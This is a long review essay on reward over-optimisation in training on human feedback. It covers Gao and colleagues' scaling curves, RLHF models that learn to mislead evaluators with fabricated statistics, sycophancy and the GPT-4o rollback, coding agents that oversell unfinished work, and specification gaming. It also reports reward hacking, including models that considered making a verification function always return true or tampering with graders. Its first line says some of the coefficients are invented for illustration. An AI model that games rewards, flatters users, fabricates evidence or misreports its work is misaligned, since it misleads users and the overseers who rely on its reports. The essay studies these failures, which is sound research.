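The paper prints no values for the coefficients, so the ones in this example are invented.

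| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $d$ at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |

In this example, best-of-$n$ reaches its peak with about 1,400 candidates and would need about 200 billion to lose the whole gain, so over-optimisation by this method mostly wastes computing time. Reinforcement learning is riskier. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The gain disappears at $e$ times the peak's $d$, so less than three times the ideal amount of training would undo it.

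KL divergence can't be used to compare how much the two methods optimise, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it to get the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues instead plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score.

It isn't obvious that the gold score should fall at all. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed around zero. Picking answers with high scores then also picks lucky noise, and the expected true reward of an answer with score $s$ is

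$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward} \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, a score of 2 means an expected true reward of 1, and a score of 4 means 2. The expected true reward is lower than the score, but more optimisation always increases it, so some other kind of error must cause the gold score to fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extrapolation error, as the policy moves away from the answers in the training data. They interpret $b$ as mostly measuring this effect, and think noise lowers $a$.

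### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ constant across all sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as parameter count grew. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect on the peak because $b$ appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the peak gold score from 1.48 to 3.01 and moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to 403.

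More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak gold score changes with the number of comparisons $M$, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family as reward models, and best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 candidates. The peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, a rule under which each tenfold increase in data adds a little less than the one before. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain,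 but the data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

They also prove a limit for a simplified model, in which the true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain can grow with $\sqrt{K}$, much like the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, until the comparisons contain no more information to use. A designer who follows this result would let the policy move further only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human labels, or with policies that learn by reinforcement.

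### How far the repairs go

The KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far a policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty kept the policy from moving as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

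A penalty can also be too strong. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested five penalty weights between 0.1 and 0.002 on story writing, and the weakest produced by far the best stories, as scored by the gold model. The runs were short and stayed close to the starting model, so the stronger penalties probably held the policy back before it reached its peak.

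*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from optimising the learned reward instead of the true one depends on the inverse of the penalty weight and on the reward model's mean squared error. But the proof assumes that errors average out across reward models, so it doesn't cover biases they all share.

Shared errors also limit ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. In a setup like Gao and colleagues', *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined the scores conservatively, so that disagreement among the models counted against an answer. The paper reports that this eliminated over-optimisation for best-of-$n$ and improved performance by up to 70 percent. With reinforcement learning, eliminating over-optimisation also required a suitable KL penalty.

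In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) were less optimistic about ensembles. Ensembles did better than a single reward model, and they did better still when their members came from separately pretrained language models instead of differing only in their final training. But some exploits survived because every member made similar mistakes. Reward models trained on the judgments of the evaluators misled by the robot hand would also have shared their mistakes.

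Fresh comparisons attack extrapolation error more directly, by labelling what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for $k$ rounds that each cover a distance of $d/k$:

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

This assumes that each round has the same coefficients and that the distances add up. If so, each round can repeat the first round's gain, and four rounds in the invented example would reach 5.9 instead of 1.48. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail after some number of rounds, and Wolf and colleagues found a plateau after about three, which suggests that the number is small.

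Wolf and colleagues' best procedure restarted from the original model each round, so it doesn't test the formula exactly, but it did make training much safer. Beyond a divergence of about 200, policies from the first round had negative gold scores, while those from the fourth stayed positive. They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. Combined models with 70 million parameters each performed worse than a single reward model trained on all the comparisons, but those with 160 million each came close to matching it.

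### Whether the curves hold for current models

The rise and fall is still common. In lecture slides on learning from human feedback, Lambert calls it the recurring shape of training runs, with the training reward climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. It also appears in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to results from such methods, with GPT-4 judging quality, and got half the error of a quadratic fit.

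Best-of-$n$ has the same problem outside text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a program scored candidate actions for a robot. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Picking actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped only modestly.

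Raychev and colleagues' experiment is closest to current practice. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and wrote which was better. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Those that reasoned first agreed with the 32-billion-parameter gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy's best gold rating was higher when it was trained with a verdict-only reward model.

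In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. (The ratings work like chess ratings, with the gold model deciding the games.) In several runs with verdict-only judges, the peak came within the last 40 of about 460 steps, so any over-optimisation had barely begun. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the fall. Raychev and colleagues did not fit Gao and colleagues' formulas to these runs, so the experiment supports the general pattern of a rise and then a fall for current models, but not the exact curves.

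The effect of the policy's own size is unsettled. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this finding rests on two sizes, and cites evidence from direct training on comparisons that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Raychev and colleagues, using reasoning judges, found that larger policies peaked earlier. Their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps, the 4-billion one after about 320, and smaller ones near the end. This is hard to compare with Gao and colleagues' result, which locates the peak by KL divergence instead of training steps. A larger policy doesn't necessarily move faster, since the larger one in Gao and colleagues' runs had moved less far after the same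 number of steps.

An imperfect reward with only well-behaved noise never causes a decline, as the calculation above shows. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), therefore goes too far in calling the eventual decline "a structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under stated conditions on the reward, decline is inevitable for best-of-$n$ and similar methods. One can reasonably expect a peak in practice, but has to measure where it lies.

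### What a gold model leaves out

The measurements show that moderate optimisation helps and heavier optimisation harms. The amount needed to cause harm rises fairly regularly with the size of the reward model. Anecdotes alone could not have shown these results. The pattern also means that an exploit is weak evidence against learned rewards in general, since the same reward model may have been useful with less optimisation.

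However, most of these experiments used a model's scores to measure harm, and those scores can be odd. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one small reward model ranked highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The top answer was "A sponge" among 10 candidates and a sentence about tornadoes among 100, which the gold model scored much lower. The top answer among 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge's 0.48.

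Raychev and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. In one of their settings, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. A reader who saw many of them would surely object to the repetition, but the gold model compared only two stories at a time.

Two kinds of evidence don't depend on a gold model. The summarisation experiment used human judgements throughout, though for only one reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used school mathematics problems with known answers, and accuracy under best-of-$n$ still rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Lowering the scores of atypical answers prevented the decline.

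Neither a gold model nor an answer key helps when people misjudge what they see. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't capture this kind of mismatch between labels and intentions, and give the robot hand as an example. If a gold model scored a hover as a grasp, its curve would keep rising while the hand hovered.

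## Language models that win approval without being right

The simulated hand earned reward because evaluators could not see the gap between its fingers and the ball. Evaluators can read every word of a written answer, but whether it is true often depends on facts outside the text. They may approve a wrong answer because they cannot see the deciding fact, as they could not see depth with the hand, because they lack the time to work out that the answer is wrong, or because it flatters them. Showing evaluators more helps only in the first case and giving them more time helps only in the second, while those who prefer flattery may keep preferring it however much they see.

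### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a language model for approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes it more persuasive without making it more accurate. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

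The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments on the same kind of question, the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly tried a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This hand-written imitation of an evaluator agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

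People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. The 35 readers had the full passage and three minutes per answer. The 10 programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
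|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures are comparable. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

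One question asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money, and supported it with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including an estimate of the gain to Australia's GDP. According to Wen and colleagues, the model fabricated the statistics. They would have been irrelevant even if genuine, because they concerned national economies and not publishers' income. One evaluator was convinced and wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The untrained model also invented evidence, but evaluators more often noticed that it was irrelevant or made no sense.

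The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on testing them. One program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was completely sure it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests.

The human results mostly support the explanation that evaluators ran out of time. Readers could consult the passage, but they had three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary pace takes about fifteen. The evaluators were also making an effort. Readers used their full time for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). However, Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so they can't say how much evaluators would have improved with more time.

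When they trained the models on true correctness instead of the flawed reward, accuracy rose, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the damage, but it doesn't show how closely that reward's flaws resembled those of a normal one.

### What the reward model had not been shown

Flaws in the reading experiment make that question hard to answer. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, examined the original code and found that the reward models scored each argument without access to the passage, so they could not check it. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage because the software cut its input to 482 tokens. GPT-4o, asked by the critics to assess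 the shortened passages, judged that 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained enough information to settle the reading question.

A model in that position can do little better than guess, and it can best increase its reward by making the guess sound good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the resulting model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. That explains why accuracy had stayed near 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

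They then gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, along with the learned reward. They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original exploit, but their control run doesn't quite support this. When they kept the newer model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, yet the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The model or prompts must therefore have mattered too.

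Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They wrote that training software commonly cuts long inputs and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long article. A reader objected in the comments that the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice and that later papers had cited the paper as a natural example.

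The reader has a point, because the paper's central claim was that misleading behaviour emerges from ordinary training, and it did not mention the missing passages. The reply also treats two different limitations as one. The reading models learned from a reward model that couldn't check a suspicious quotation against the article, while the people who later judged their answers could check it but had little time. Lang and colleagues, whose mathematics of partial views describes the first limitation, call this experiment the work most closely related to theirs.

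It remains true that people accepted many more wrong answers from a model trained with a judge that could not check them. But the experiment gives no estimate of how often a well-built training run would have this effect. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes were more convincing than before. The programming result is less affected, although the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

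### Agreement in the preference data

Unlike the evaluators in that study, people who ask a chatbot for advice usually have a personal stake in the answer, and they may reward the chatbot for taking their side. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief or praising weak work. Wang and colleagues class it with wordiness and excessive politeness as a surface feature that a policy can use to raise its reward.

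The human comparisons used to train reward models already favour answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed part of a public dataset from Anthropic, describing each pair of answers by 23 features and fitting a statistical model to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so a model trained on such comparisons has to trade one against the other when it cannot satisfy both.

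Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore used a language model to judge both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied this to Anthropic's dataset, Chatbot Arena's, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The last two columns give the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

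| Dataset | More agreeable answer chosen | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer chosen | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. This counts against the idea that human feedback teaches flattery simply because people always like it. But Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured answers that sided with them on moral and personal questions where they were in the wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model trained on data full of correct claims may learn that agreement is good in general, even if people had good reasons to prefer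 agreement in that data. They could not test this because they did not train models on the data.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A weak preference can have a large effect once a policy optimises against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. In terms of the starting model $\pi_0$, the learned reward $r$ and the KL penalty's weight $\beta$, the ideal trained policy $\pi_\beta$ satisfies

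$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Training makes endorsement more common exactly when endorsement correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ across the starting model's answers. Because the exponential gives very high scores extra weight, a few endorsing answers with such scores can make endorsement more common even if corrections score better on average.

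Strong optimisation can turn a slight preference among evaluators into a large change in a model's behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that evaluators choose an endorsing answer over a correcting one 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. If every endorsing answer scores 0.2 more than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. With the evaluators' preference unchanged, a model that started out endorsing the false belief 30 percent of the time would do so 34 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 76 percent with $\beta = 0.1$ and 96 percent with $\beta = 0.05$.

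Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On about 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, which were the majority.

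This evidence suggests, but cannot establish, that evaluators preferred the flattering answer. Shapira and colleagues note that an evaluator may favour a reply because it feels supportive, or may share the user's mistake and think the reply that agrees with it is true. The comparisons look the same in both cases. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person is the most likely to hold the mistaken belief. Chatbot users who rate the replies to their own prompts are in this position.

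Experiments with chatbot users show this preference more directly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them. In one study, participants also trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. They apparently mistook flattery for good judgement, so the preference is hard to fix by asking raters to be honest.

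### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

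OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It said the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

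Before release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the tests that decided on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions.

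The trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied on the same kind of judgement that had helped cause it. If users' ratings favour agreeable answers, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a test based on them. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the answers deserved it.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, notes that documentation for the later GPT-5 describes a reward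 signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

This is the clearest case of people rewarding an answer because they liked it, and it happened in a product rather than a laboratory. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much users' ratings contributed. The complaint about short-term feedback also fits a different cause, which is that users rate answers before they can know the results. Someone encouraged to go through with a rash decision can't yet see how it will turn out, just as the shopping customers rated a chatbot before their purchase arrived.

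### Current models and what lowers the rate

Estimates of how common sycophancy is depend on what one counts. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more considerations in favour of their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. This measure includes agreement with users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only unwarranted agreement, using 3,298 messages designed to invite it. Rates ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent across 14 models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro and have since had successors. Some Claude models were close to zero, so a heavily trained chatbot need not be sycophantic, though the study doesn't show which part of their training made the difference.

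The models gave in most often, 34.2 percent of the time on average, when the user seemed least willing to hear disagreement. The average was 14.0 percent when the user invited disagreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised every model's rate, by an average of 7 percentage points, while someone else's profile made little difference. Leaving the profile out when a question calls for a factual correction is therefore an easy precaution, although these users were invented and the effect on real ones may differ.

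Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. In the invented example, subtracting 0.2 would return endorsement to 30 percent at any strength of optimisation. They prove that training with the smallest sufficient penalty gives the policy closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. They did not train a model this way, but earlier work they cite reduced sycophancy by penalising agreement when picking the best of many answers. Applying the penalty requires a program that recognises endorsement, and a policy may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the program misses.

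They also see their results as a reason to replace human judges with written rules or other models, which would not necessarily favour agreement as people do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results make this less promising. They chose 20 desirable qualities that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for them, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the instructions for social harmony, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent when the instructions favoured the opposite qualities. The effect was small but went in the same direction for all 20 qualities.

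Choosing different evaluators may help more. In the Community Alignment dataset, the preferred answers were slightly less agreeable than the rejected ones when the user's moral claim was wrong. This could be due to the evaluators, their instructions or the questions, and nobody has yet trained otherwise identical models on the different datasets to find out.

With coding agents, the problem is more often that the user doesn't see what happened. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of overselling success in around 2 percent. Transluce counts declaring unfinished work done and concealing errors as overselling. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the hovering hand as an early example of the problem that these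 agents now show in more elaborate forms. In both cases, the person sees an appearance of success and not the work itself. But Transluce didn't measure what caused the behaviour, and an agent might oversell its work without ever having won approval for doing so.

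## How exploits of learned rewards compare with failures of hand-written ones

The hovering hand and the boat that circled for points have long appeared together in a public list started by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind.

### One list for both

Krakovna posted the list in April 2018 with 30 examples, many of them from other people's collections. By the time she first reviewed the project, readers had sent in another 20 through an online form. The list had around 60 examples when she and her colleagues published DeepMind's post on specification gaming in April 2020.

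Krakovna and colleagues reason that people can avoid writing a specification for every corner case by learning the reward from human feedback. They warn, however, that the reward model may not learn what the designers want, either because the feedback is mistaken, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, or because the model generalises poorly. They add that further feedback can correct exploits of the reward model. That is right for poor generalisation, but not for the hand, because there the feedback itself was mistaken.

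In an unofficial copy of the spreadsheet stored in April 2024, headed *Specification Gaming Examples*, six of the 62 entries are exploits of learned rewards: the hand, the endless Pong rallies, three Atari games from Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, and the robot that fooled an image classifier with a peculiar arm movement. A later unofficial copy, undated and confusingly headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries, including the same six and a few borderline cases involving language models, such as one on sycophancy.

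Roughly one entry in ten is therefore about a learned reward, but that share is almost no evidence of which kind of reward fails more often. The 2024 copy credits five of the six entries to Jan Leike, who co-wrote both of the Atari papers. If Leike hadn't sent them in, learned rewards might have looked nearly free of exploits. Seven of the entries on hand-written rewards are about simulated creatures, mostly evolved ones, and some of those date from 1994, long before anyone trained large neural networks on human comparisons.

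Each entry on the list proves that a failure can happen, but even 60 entries don't give a failure rate, because nobody recorded how many agents learned their tasks without incident under either kind of reward. People also tend to submit striking or funny failures, so the list includes a hand that only appears to grasp a ball but would probably leave out a reward model that makes a robot slightly clumsy.

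*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) criticizes research on reward hacking more broadly, because researchers usually don't know the true reward for each output and so infer hacking from later evaluations, separate tests or anecdotes.

Some newer tests provide rates. Rogero cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of attempts on an early set of programming tasks. In a review by the software company Cursor, an auditing model judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known answer, instead of working one out, in 63 percent of its successful solutions on another programming benchmark. These figures are more informative than a list, but they describe behaviour on tests scored by programs and don't compare agents trained on learned and hand-written rewards.

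### Whether one label fits

To call a behaviour specification gaming, we need to know what the literal objective was. For the boat, it was the game's score. For a learned reward, it could be the task the evaluators had in mind, the judgements they gave, or the output of the network trained on those judgements.

The hovering hand didn't do the task, but it satisfied the human evaluators and earned a high reward. The Pong rallies scored well only with the reward network, since the program that judged the clips would have rated a won point higher. The later copy of the list shows the same difference in its column for the misspecified goal, which is to maximise human feedback on grasping for the hand and to maximise the reward model's output for the Atari games.

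One label can cover all these cases if "the literal objective" means whatever number training maximises, which seems a reasonable use of the term. But using one label obscures a practical difference, because people can read the rule for scoring points in a boat race but can't read a reward model's rule from its weights.

#### Gaming and tampering

Krakovna also distinguishes gaming a reward's design from tampering with its implementation. The boat is an example of gaming, because the designers chose the wrong thing to score. In Q\*bert, an agent found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it close to a million points. Krakovna classes this as tampering, because the intended scoring rule was fine but the software implemented it incorrectly.

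The hand is harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2020 post that a specification always exists physically, as a program on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and that an agent may be able to change it. Their example is a traffic system that nudges users towards destinations that are easier to reach. When people give feedback throughout training, they are part of what produces the reward. By hovering, the hand changed what the evaluators approved of, and so changed the reward function, whereas the boat's circling did not change the number of points for a target.

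The hand gamed a badly designed reward if we count the evaluators' judgements as part of the design, or interfered with a sensor if we count the evaluators and their camera as one. Both descriptions fit, and both suggest giving the evaluators a better view.

An implementation can also fail without any action by the agent. The 2024 copy includes a language model from Ziegler and colleagues' project that wrote obscene text because a programming error had reversed the sign of its reward, though the reward model itself may have been sound. The same error reversed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the text stayed fluent.

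When Krakovna first discussed the distinction, she knew of no real case in which an agent had gained control of the channel that delivered its reward. Language models that write code have since come much closer. Rogero quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models in training, including one that considered making a verification function always return true. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect automatic graders, a model's first attempts to modify its grader may fail and become rarer until they seem to have stopped, but later attempts may succeed, especially when reward is hard to earn honestly.

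#### When the reward is right and the agent still goes wrong

An agent can also learn a bad goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. Each correct visit earned a reward, and each wrong one a penalty. During training, the agent learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced that partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it received.

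The reward in this case was correct throughout. Visiting the spheres in order and following the partner had led to the same behaviour in training, and the agent learned to follow the partner. One way to recognise such a case is to check the reward during the bad behaviour. The agent was losing reward while it followed the wrong partner, whereas the boat's score was high while it circled.

The repair is also different, because it can leave the reward unchanged. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, fixed this. DeepMind (2022) collects examples of goal misgeneralisation in a separate spreadsheet.

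Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* sorts failures by whether the training data was incorrect and whether the system acts competently towards a goal. In specification gaming, the data is incorrect and the system competently pursues a goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the data is correct but the system competently pursues the wrong goal. When a system breaks down in a new situation, the data is correct but the system does not act competently towards a goal.

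With a learned reward, the comparisons that train the reward model can be correct while the rewards that train the policy are wrong, as happened in the Pong test. The policy's behaviour there was specification gaming, but the reward model had generalised badly from correct data, which is closer to what happened to the agent with the spheres.

The workbook's quiz includes InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human feedback, which gave detailed instructions when a user asked how to break into a neighbour's house. Shah and colleagues class such answers as goal misgeneralisation because they think the model learned to be informative even when this is harmful. That classification is correct if training never rewarded harmful answers. If evaluators preferred them, or the reward model overrated them, the failure was in the reward. The behaviour looks the same in either case, so telling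 them apart would require checking the evaluators' comparisons and the reward model's scores.

### Finding and repairing the error

The table compares the boat with two exploits of learned rewards, one caused by evaluator error and the other by extrapolation error.

| | Boat race | Hovering hand | Pong rallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error was | The scoring rule | The evaluators' judgements | The network's predictions about new behaviour |
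| Whether anyone could have found it before training | Yes, by working out what the rule rewards | Yes, by checking what the camera leaves out | Only by testing the network on long rallies |
| Repair | Change the rule | Show depth | Collect comparisons of the new behaviour |
| What carries over to another task | General rules about rewards for progress | The habit of checking what evaluators can see | The procedure for collecting comparisons |

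The advantage of hand-written rewards in the second row is easy to overrate, because reading a rule is easier than predicting every way of collecting reward under it. Anyone could have looked up how CoastRunners awards points, yet OpenAI still misjudged what the score would reward.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing hand-written graders on large numbers of generated answers before training begins, to find wrong answers that a faulty grader accepts and a stricter one rejects. An agent can find the same answers without seeing the grader's code, by trying many answers and observing the rewards. A false-positive rate of zero on the test doesn't make a grader safe, because it applies only to the answers that the test generated. Researchers can test a reward model in the same way, but for a goal like elegance there is no stricter grader to compare it with.

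Mathematics problems with known answers do allow the two kinds of reward to be compared, and Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They compared programs that match a model's answer with the known one against language models that judge whether the two are equivalent. When the programs accepted an answer, it was right more than 99 percent of the time. But they rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, because fixed rules may not recognise "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as the same. They rejected correct answers more often when those came from stronger models.

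The researchers then had a small language model re-examine the answers that the program had rejected. Using this combination as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model raised the best average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. Up to this point, nothing had exploited the small model's judgments.

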